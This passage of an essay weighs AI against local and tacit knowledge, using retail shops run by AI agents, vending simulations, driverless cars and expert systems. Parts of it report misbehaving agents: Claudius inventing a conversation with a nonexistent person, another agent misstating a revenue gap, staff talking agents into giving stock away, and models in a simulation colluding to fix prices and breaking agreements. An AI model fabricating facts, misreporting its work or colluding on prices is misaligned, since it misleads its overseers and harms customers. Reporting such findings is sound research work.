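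This reverses the result. Headquarters can own both cafés, but if it works with only one manager, the other café is useless and there is nothing to coordinate. The factor λ therefore drops out of the manager's reward. In the example, she expects $10 if headquarters owns her café and $16 if she owns it, while headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is therefore better, no matter how valuable coordination would otherwise have been.

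If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it along with the café, and the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI does this by making written records easier to search, learning skills from recordings of people at work, and finding patterns that no person had noticed, such as signs of fraud. Their retail example is Walmart, where analysts at headquarters study detailed sales data from the stores. They suggest that such a system can now hold more information than the local shopkeeper has about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

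Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can handle only K of its N cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 20 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters needs λ above 2.44 if it can keep up with ten of them, but only above 1.22 if it can keep up with all 20. AI systems that can read a thousand pages at once raise K, the number of cafés a headquarters can keep up with. This makes central ownership more attractive even if the systems learn nothing new about any café.

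Retail chains began collecting local knowledge at headquarters long before language models existed. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. The chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk, so this decline does not measure the effect of better information. But it does suggest that much of what a shopkeeper knew was easy to codify without a general reasoner.

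The model cannot show how fast a newcomer learns, because it treats knowledge as either transferable or not and assumes that acquiring it takes no time. When a real café's manager leaves, the owner will hire a stranger, who may sell the wrong cakes for a few months and then do nearly as well as the old manager. Sales records also show only what customers bought, not what they would have bought if the café had stocked it.

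### Which way the knowledge flows

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb's reply to the chapter, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the manual already codifies many local decisions, while headquarters has the marketing and supply chain skills. An AI system that transferred those skills to a local restaurant owner could let her forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise.

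In the formula, this raises α. If AI lets a manager do 70% as well alone instead of 20%, the gain from coordination has to exceed 3.1 instead of 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but still expect centralisation where λ is high and α is low. So the two sides disagree mainly about how AI will change α, which the model does not determine. Goldfarb's best evidence is how quickly AI has spread to individuals, with 40% of American adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024.

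Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. His caution is justified because the café franchise buys flour and rents buildings at market prices, which a fully planned economy would not have. Mises's objection was about those prices, and the model does not address it.

Some knowledge also can't be transferred because it doesn't exist yet. For example, the price that Kiesling's buyer would pay for sparkling water isn't settled until she has to choose. Headquarters can get this kind of knowledge only through real-world trials, which take time.

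Suppose a shop sells ten copies of a book each week, and a higher price would cut this to eight. Sales also vary by chance, typically by about the square root of their average. For the difference to be twice as large as the chance variation, the shopkeeper has to try each price for T weeks, where

2T = 2√(10T + 8T)

This gives T = 18, so she needs 36 weeks to settle one price, and by then her customers may have changed. A chain with 100 similar shops could charge the old price in half of them and the new one in the rest, and get a clear answer in a week.

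The objection therefore limits what AI can infer from records, but the advantage goes to whoever can run many trials at once (the number of trials is k in the learning-time formula), not to small owners. The chain learns little from these trials about how one street differs from the others. If a single owner ran every shop in the country, the only experiments would be those the owner thought worth trying, whereas independent shopkeepers sometimes succeed with ideas that a head office would have turned down.

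People may also have reasons to hide what they know. The manager in the example could earn $6 alone because of her knowledge, and she loses that $6 when headquarters acquires it. Unless someone compensates her, she has reason to keep some of what she knows to herself, as workers often do. Customers likewise do not reveal the most they would pay, and suppliers do not reveal the least they would accept. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention misaligned incentives as one cost of passing information between people, but in their model, knowledge that AI has codified simply passes from one party to another.

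### Claude runs the office shop

In 2025, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tested some of these ideas on a tiny scale. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how its AI model Claude managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment.

The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes. When it needed shelves filled or goods ordered, it emailed Andon Labs. Employees there did the physical work and also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

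Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But the shop lost money. In a chart Anthropic published, the shop's net value fell most sharply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others wanted cubes too, and Claudius bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

The table lists the main errors and who had the information that would have prevented them.

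| Error | What Claudius needed to know | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | What the cubes cost | The supplier, and Claudius itself after buying them |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink | That they cost $15 online | Anyone with a web browser |
| Charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held it for free | That the fridge was there | A customer, who told it |
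| Offered Anthropic staff 25% off | That about 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff | A customer, who told it |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Its own payment details | The people who set up the shop |

Few of these are failures of local knowledge in Hayek's sense. Only people on the spot would know about the free fridge, but a customer told Claudius about it in one sentence and Claudius did not change the price. When another customer questioned the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also invented facts, including a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs.

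The shop's main difficulty was remembering information and acting on it. Claudius needed notes because its full history would not fit into what the model could read at once, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main problems. The company also suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to customers' requests, including requests for discounts.

### Better records and a checklist

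Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes what happened after the company changed the setup. Anthropic replaced the AI model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices and deliveries, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now create payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered.

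Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request for it. Its prices went up and its promised deliveries took longer, but both became realistic. A human shopkeeper does this research out of habit, and Anthropic wrote the habit down for Claudius. It compared this to how procedures preserve a company's memory of earlier mistakes.

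Seymour Cash, a second AI agent acting as Claudius's chief executive, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free gifts by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and got the remaining gap wrong by about $64.

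A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, did better because it had a separate job. Many of its products made a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, especially after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to pay others to engrave them.

The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated", but again gives a chart rather than a total. The company upgraded the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which made them easier customers.

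Claudius still missed legal problems. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both rules are public, and the model very probably had information about them, but Claudius did not check, just as the models that Collins tested did not question a neutron star of ten solar masses.

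Staff could also easily mislead Claudius because it believed what they told it. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that a colleague named Mihir was the real chief executive.

Journalists did more damage when Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the newspaper's staff quickly manipulated the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

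A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, seemed harder to fool. About 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to trick it while it was buying supplies for a conference (Fortune, 2026). It refused to order firearms and marijuana, and rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. But requests for illegal goods are easier to recognise than a plausible request for a discount, so this doesn't show that Vendo would have done better in the Journal's newsroom.

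### Simulated shops

Project Vend grew out of *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an AI model ran a single vending machine. The model researched products, wrote emails, checked its balance, and passed physical tasks such as stocking the machine to a second agent that stood in for human workers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a second version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in that year.

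AI models have fallen well short of that. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a variant where several models ran machines on the same street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182. Competition lowers profits, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The models could email each other and quickly tried to fix prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, while Claude broke 11 agreements.

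*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a simulation closer to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's headquarters. One AI agent runs 20 vending machines in factories, campuses, housing, offices and shopping areas for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The researchers modelled the customers on six months of sales from 99 real machines. Tastes differ between the sites, and the agent has to infer them from sales. New stock takes about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan.

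Shi and colleagues compared five AI models with a simple program that follows fixed rules. The program estimates demand from the past 30 days of sales, restocks weekly and adjusts prices through small trials.

| Manager | Average final net assets (thousand yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% |
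| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% |

All the models made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules, and it did so in each of its three runs. Even Sol did not match products to places very well. At regular checks, the profit gap between its arrangement and the best rearrangement of the products it already stocked was about 7%, compared with 2.6% for the fixed rules. Each model had only three runs, all in the same simulated world, so the ranking could change under other conditions.

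The models also showed little sign of learning as they went. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Seasons and stock levels had also changed, so Shi and colleagues do not treat the slowdown as proof. They give a clearer example from day 163, when GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines although the warehouse had only three units. It corrected the order, then made the same mistake five days later. Claudius had similarly gone back to its discount codes.

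AutoVend is an easy version of Hayek's problem. The agent can look up every sale in a database, and its customers never lie, haggle or ask for something that is not in the catalogue. The researchers also chose how strongly customers respond to prices, because their records were not enough to determine it. The local knowledge consists of 20 patterns of demand, and a short program with good arithmetic can learn enough about them to beat four of the five AI models. Sol's result suggests that a capable model can do even better when the information comes in this form.

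### Shops and a café open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. SFist (2026) reports that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. The founders said they did not expect the shop to be very profitable. Luna chose the goods, mostly books, games, candles and other household items, and hired people to work there. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handled pricing, stock and suppliers, while attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

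Luna failed to schedule any staff for the opening day and, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), bought more candles than the shop needed. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Luna scheduled too few people for the busy weekends until the team discussed it with the agent. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even.

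The shop took in far less. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, puts revenue after about five months at around $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. The AI alone had cost Andon Labs about as much. By comparison, dividing GPT-6.1 Sol's gains in AutoVend by its reported efficiency gives a computing bill of about $240 for six simulated months. Luna also had to answer emails, watch security cameras, deal with contractors and message its staff, and the simulation leaves out most of this work.

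The reports of the shop's losses conflict. etailment says just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, a loss of nearly $40,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays the New York Times, says the shop was down $62,000 after four months. One of them may have confused the money lost with the money left. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, so the smaller loss probably doesn't include all of the shop's costs.

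The shop also had very little sales data to learn from, because it took in only $130 a day. If a typical item costs $25, that is about five sales a day across the whole stock, too few to show within several months whether a slightly lower price helped any one product. But Luna could have caught some of its errors without sales data. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25, a price anyone can look up.

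Luna's employees supplied much of what it lacked. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the lateness policy it had written. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the website of the shop, Andon Market, describes an agent that makes most daily decisions alone and asks a human board when it gets stuck.

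Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Mona handled permits and utilities efficiently, where the requirements are written down, but struggled in the kitchen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

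The missing stove is a simple example of local knowledge. Any barista could have mentioned it, and a newcomer who walked into the kitchen would have noticed at once. Mona could have asked for a list of the equipment before ordering any food. Not asking did little harm, and one conversation corrected the mistake.

Ordering bread was harder. PC Gamer reports that Mona sometimes ordered far too much and sometimes none, so on some days the café had no sandwiches. Ordering the right amount requires estimating how many people will come in each day and remembering to place the order before the bakery's deadline. By early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

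## Driving in traffic

Driving takes skill that people cannot fully explain and knowledge of how people drive in a particular place. Several scholars used it as an example of a task that would be very hard or impossible for computers. Since 2020, the public in Phoenix has been able to hire cars with nobody at the wheel, which tests those predictions.

### What the theorists said

Polanyi remarked in *The Tacit Dimension* that even thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. He was writing about people, not making a forecast about machines.

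In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers would take over. They argued that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down its rules. One of their examples of a task that did not meet this condition was turning left across oncoming traffic. So many factors affect the decision that they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.

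Lowney (2026) reports in *The Rise of the Machine* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars because the skill could not be laid out as explicit instructions, but gives no reference. Lowney also reports, citing two pages of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, that Collins argued computers would never drive to a destination in traffic.

Those pages are more careful than Lowney's summary. Collins says that no machine could make the social judgements that such activities require, "nor is it possible to imagine how to invent such machines". He then describes how conventions differ between countries. Italian drivers expect the unexpected and leave much of the responsibility for safety to others on the road, while British and American drivers become enraged when someone breaks the rules. When Collins visited China in 2005, his driver crossed an elevated highway and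 left it by the ramp that other cars were using to enter. The cars coming up the ramp passed on either side, and the Chinese passengers did not find this unusual.

Collins concluded that no written description could capture the right way to drive, and that people learn it only through experience, which differs from country to country. He did not say the problem would never be solved. In his reply to Lowney, he wrote that the book contained no prophecy, but he expected that a solution would not come "by incremental steps from what we know now".

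### From the desert to paid rides

In March 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entry covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a course in a mock town, where they had to obey traffic law and deal with other cars. Google hired many of the engineers from Stanford's team and started the project later called Waymo in January 2009.

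Much of what drivers know about turning left in traffic has never been written down. Waymo's cars measure their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which times reflected laser pulses to find distances. Neural networks trained on labelled recordings identify cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and others trained on records of real traffic predict what each will do next. The software then chooses a path that fits those predictions.

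In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network to copy human driving from 30 million examples, about 60 days' worth. It still failed in complex situations, partly because good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake. It did better when the researchers penalised collisions and added invented examples in which the car had drifted off course. Engineers can easily produce more such examples in simulation by replaying a real junction with a faster oncoming car or a pedestrian who steps out later.

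In October 2020, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix, more than 16 years after the first desert race and almost 12 after Google began its project. By then, the company had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. Google had spent $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, and Waymo raised another $3 billion in 2020. Alphabet, its parent company, doesn't publish what it spent in between. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a rival, Cruise, and stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024, so the spending of a successful company like Waymo doesn't show what a typical attempt costs.

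At 20 miles an hour, 20 million miles takes a million hours, or 114 years of continuous driving. American states commonly require teenagers to complete about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo could reduce the calendar time only by running many cars at once (k in the learning-time formula). Suppose a strange event happens once in a million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it once in 83 years, but a fleet of 3,900 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter it every two or three days. Engineers can then add the event to the simulator, retrain the software and install it in every car.

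### Getting other drivers to give way

Early self-driving cars had trouble with the manoeuvre that Levy and Murnane chose, the unprotected left turn. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes this turn, which has no arrow or stop sign to hold back the traffic, as one of the hardest for any driver. *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* reports that residents of Chandler, near Phoenix, said they hated Waymo's vans, which hesitated at such a turn near the company's office.

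The newsletter *Apperceptive*, written by Sam, explains that a car which only projects the speeds of other vehicles will almost never predict that it can turn safely in real traffic. Suppose an oncoming car is 100 metres away, travelling at 20 metres a second, and the turn takes six seconds. At that speed the car would arrive after five, so the turn looks unsafe. But if its driver brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, she covers only 84 metres in those six seconds. A human driver turns because he expects her to let him in, which is the kind of social judgement Collins had in mind.

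Google's self-driving cars followed traffic law so strictly that human drivers did not know how to react to them, according to a New York Times report relayed in Stevenson (2015), *Breaking the Law Is Safer When Everyone Else Is Breaking It*. By late 2025, the Wall Street Journal was comparing Waymo's cars to New York cabs because they drove so assertively.

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's driverless cars became safe at intersections. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo employees did most of the work, and it is difficult to match roads and reporting standards between the two groups, but the difference is too large for those problems to explain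 easily.

Much of the time since 2009 may have gone into making rare failures rarer and showing that they were rare. Fortune (2015) relayed the view of two Michigan researchers that only extensive monitoring on real roads was likely to show that a car had the judgement to know when to bend a law. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much monitoring a claim about deaths would need. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, then a fleet that has driven m miles without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, to be at least as safe when

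m = −ln(0.05)/r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company's driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Waymo's cars had driven only about 200 million miles without a driver by mid-2026. A company therefore needs more miles to prove that its cars rarely kill people than to make them drive well.

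### How long a new city takes

Waymo's expansion into later cities gives a rough measure of how much local knowledge matters, because the cars can already drive when they arrive. The table shows the time from the month Waymo said it would test or open in a city to the month it opened driverless rides to the public.

| City | Waymo announced it was coming | Public driverless rides | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
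| Phoenix | April 2016 | October 2020 | 54 |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | November 2024 | 25 |
| Austin | August 2023 | March 2025 | 19 |
| Atlanta | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 |
| Miami | December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 |
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 |
| San Diego | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |

The interval fell from four and a half years to about a year, but it has not clearly fallen further since 2025. The dates are imperfect because Google had already tested cars in Austin in 2015, Waymo drove in Atlanta before announcing a service there, and Waymo often admits riders in batches. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa gradually, to people who had signed up.

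Learning local driving habits probably takes up only part of the remaining months. Waymo also has to map the streets, find depots and chargers, get permits where states require them, and give rides to its own employees before it admits the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that the airport in Los Angeles still did not admit Waymo's cars in November 2026, and that local drivers in San Diego complained that the cars were taking up public charging points. The table therefore gives an upper limit on the learning time, and the true figure may be weeks. Outsiders cannot easily work out how many miles each city needed, because Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026).

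The company can expand faster even if the interval stays steady, because it can prepare several cities at once. It opened three on the same day in September 2026.

### School buses in Austin

Driving in a new city sometimes revealed problems that had not appeared in earlier ones. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Austin, the school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses at least 19 times between August and late November 2025. Five of these happened in November, after Waymo had updated its software to correct the fault. In December it issued a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, which consisted of another software update.

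The district's police said that about 98% of people ticketed once for passing a bus were never ticketed again, and concluded that people were learning while the cars were not. The comparison is harsh because it treats all of Waymo's cars in the city as one driver, who passes far more buses than any person does. But the first correction failed, and the district reported more violations in January 2026, after lending Waymo buses for a day of data collection. Federal safety investigators opened a case that month.

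Every state has a version of the rule and learner drivers read it in a handbook, so it is neither tacit nor peculiar to Austin. The cars had trouble recognising when it applied, with buses at different angles and lights that changed as the car approached. Every car also had the same fault, since fleet learning spreads a mistake as widely as a skill, and a correction shared across the fleet helps only if it works.

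### Maps and remote helpers

Waymo codifies much of its local knowledge before it carries passengers in a new area. People drive its cars around to build a detailed three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car compares this map with its sensor data, so it can work out where a traffic light should be even when a lorry is in the way. Maps go out of date, as Hayek would expect, but when one car detects a closed lane, Waymo can send that information to the others.

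When a situation is ambiguous to its software, a car can request help from a person, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one helper for about 43 cars.

The helpers do not always give a car the information it lacks. In one of the Austin cases, in January 2026, a car stopped for a bus and asked whether the bus's signals were active. The helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Relying on helpers can also cause delays. When a power cut in December 2025 darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that some stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

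Collins anticipated an arrangement like this when he imagined a machine that follows a stored list of social rules, with a person always at hand to update the list. He said that all the social intelligence would then belong to the attendant, and the machine would be "the attendant's marionette". This describes the answer about the bus quite well but ordinary driving poorly, because one person cannot control 43 cars in city traffic. Human drivers also depend on other people to keep them up to date, through road signs, police officers and changes to the law.

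### Companies that skip the detailed maps

Tesla and the London company Wayve say their cars do not need detailed maps. If local knowledge is a small part of driving, the two companies should be able to enter new cities much faster than Waymo.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising in each car, and began removing these supervisors in January 2026. It planned to open in seven more cities by the middle of that year, but had opened in only two of them, Dallas and Houston, by the end of June. By mid-November it ran cars without supervisors in eight cities, though it still used safety drivers around San Francisco. Tesla expanded faster than Waymo did in its early years, but some of its service areas were small. Its Tampa service covered 24 square miles when it opened, while Waymo's in Los Angeles covered more than 210.

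Tesla has published much less evidence than Waymo that its cars drive well. They had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026, a small fraction of Waymo's total. In January, the news site Electrek estimated that the fleet had crashed about once every 55,000 miles, compared with once every 200,000 for human drivers if unreported crashes are included. The human rate is uncertain, but an employee was on board to prevent crashes for most of the Tesla miles, so the true gap could be larger. Tesla still opens one bounded area at a time, even though it doesn't use detailed maps.

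The most direct figure for how much driving it takes to learn local habits comes from Wayve. It trained its software mainly on British roads and then took it to the United States, where people drive on the other side. Wayve reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought the software's performance close to its British level. That is only ten times a teenager's practice. But the figure is the company's own, and Wayve measured performance by how often a person at the wheel had to intervene, which doesn't show whether the cars could drive without one.

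### Wrong about machines, or right about experience?

By November 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays TechCrunch. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025 as the fleet grew, though most were minor and Waymo reports fewer crashes per mile each year since 2023. In November 2026, California barred driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its cities.

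The claim that computers could never drive is therefore false. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules of a left turn, but wrong to infer that this would stop a machine from making one. Engineers instead let software learn the pattern from examples, much as subjects in an experiment Polanyi often cited learned which syllables preceded an electric shock.

Lowney argues that Dreyfus and Collins were "not really" wrong, because a neural network resembles human tacit knowledge. The network combines many small clues into one result, and nobody can fully work out from the result how it used each clue. This reasonably defends the view that driving knowledge is tacit, but not a prediction that machines could not acquire it.

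Collins was right that the conventions have to be learned from experience. No company has produced a safe driverless car by reasoning from physics and the highway code. But he expected that progress would not be incremental, and that looks wrong for driving, since the cars went from seven miles of desert to a mock town, then one suburb, then 15 cities. He could fairly reply that the software only captures habits at one moment, as he said of a phrase book, and would fall behind if people stopped updating it, but the updates are now routine and each one goes to thousands of cars.

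His examples came from differences between countries, which Waymo's driving in American cities barely tests. China, his most extreme case, is a better test, and driverless taxis have carried paying passengers there since 2022. Their makers trained them on Chinese roads, so they learned the local conventions directly instead of adapting from another country's. Delhi would be harder. *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (Claims Journal, 2017) described luxury cars there sharing poorly marked lanes with scooters, bicycles and the occasional cow.

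The 16 years are also weak evidence of how long a general reasoner would need. Waymo's early software had to learn to recognise pedestrians and had no information about why one might run after a ball. A teenager already knows such things from years of living among people, and needs 50 hours of practice. An AI system with a similar understanding of the world might need far fewer miles than Waymo did to learn to drive, but the number of miles needed to show that it rarely kills anyone would stay the same.

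## Learning skill from records of work

Offices, call centres and building sites produce records of skilled people at work, and an AI system can learn from them much as Waymo's cars learned from recordings of traffic. Each recorded case is a trial that somebody else has already run, so a newcomer who studies a million of them gets a large n in the learning-time formula without waiting for any τ to pass. But AI researchers first tried the more obvious method of asking experts how they did their work.

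### Asking the experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules from specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections with several hundred rules, largely from doctors at Stanford. One rule was that if a bacterium is round, grows in chains and holds a particular dye, it is probably a streptococcus, with a confidence of 0.7 out of 1. To get such rules, an engineer interviewed a doctor, ran the program on past patients, showed the doctor its mistakes and revised the rules.

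This could work very well in a narrow field. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients. MYCIN's treatments got an acceptability rating of 65%, and no member of the Stanford faculty got above 62.5%.

But the interviews took a long time. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, saw extracting knowledge from experts as the critical obstacle, and the field came to call it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The rules also went out of date, a problem closer to Hayek's point about changing local knowledge than to Polanyi's about tacit knowledge. Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to choose the parts for each customer's computer. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and engineers changed about half of them every year as the company changed its products.

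Commercial interest in expert systems collapsed around 1990 for several reasons. Experts had difficulty stating rules, but the programs were also expensive to maintain and failed badly on cases outside their rules. Cheap desktop computers also undercut the special machines that many of the programs ran on.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts do not follow rules at all. In their view, when an engineer asks an expert for her rules, she recalls the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses, so a program built from them performs like a beginner.

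In a small 1980 test, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from what a plant pathologist told them, and a program derived the other from descriptions of nearly 300 diseased plants, each with the correct diagnosis. On more than 300 other plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules about 98%.

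The pathologist could evidently diagnose the plants better than he could explain how. His skill could still be put into words, since the program's rules were also statements about leaves and stems that anyone could read. He lacked an accurate account of his own practice, and the examples supplied it.

### Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 the economist David Autor named the general difficulty Polanyi's paradox. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, he started from the same premise as Levy and Murnane and argued that people cannot specify many of the things they do easily, which helped explain why computers had replaced so many clerks and so few cleaners or managers. In his 2026 lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he traces the rule-following computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801.

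Autor described two ways around the paradox. One is to simplify the surroundings until a machine needs no judgement, as factories do. He put Google's driverless car partly in this category because it depended on detailed maps. The other is to let a machine learn from examples, though he found the learning programs of the time inconsistent.

Learning from examples works as follows. Suppose a company has many records, each consisting of a situation xᵢ and the expert's response yᵢ. A model with adjustable numbers θ gives a probability to every possible response. Training changes θ so as to increase

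Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

which makes the experts' actual responses as probable as possible. The weight wᵢ lets the company count some records more than others. The expert only has to do her job, and nobody needs to know why her response was right.

Learning from records of work removes the need for stated rules, but the records still have to contain whatever the expert was responding to. If a salesman lowers his price because the customer sounds hesitant, a written transcript may not show the hesitation. A model will copy the habits of bad workers as readily as those of good ones unless somebody weights the examples or otherwise marks which responses worked.

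### Suggestions from the best support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the most careful study of this method in a workplace. It covers 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for an American company that sells business software. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent working out what was wrong.

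An AI company built a tool for these agents on top of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The company trained it on the firm's past chats, labeled with how long each had taken and whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by the best performers. During a conversation, the tool suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore, and linked to the firm's technical documents.

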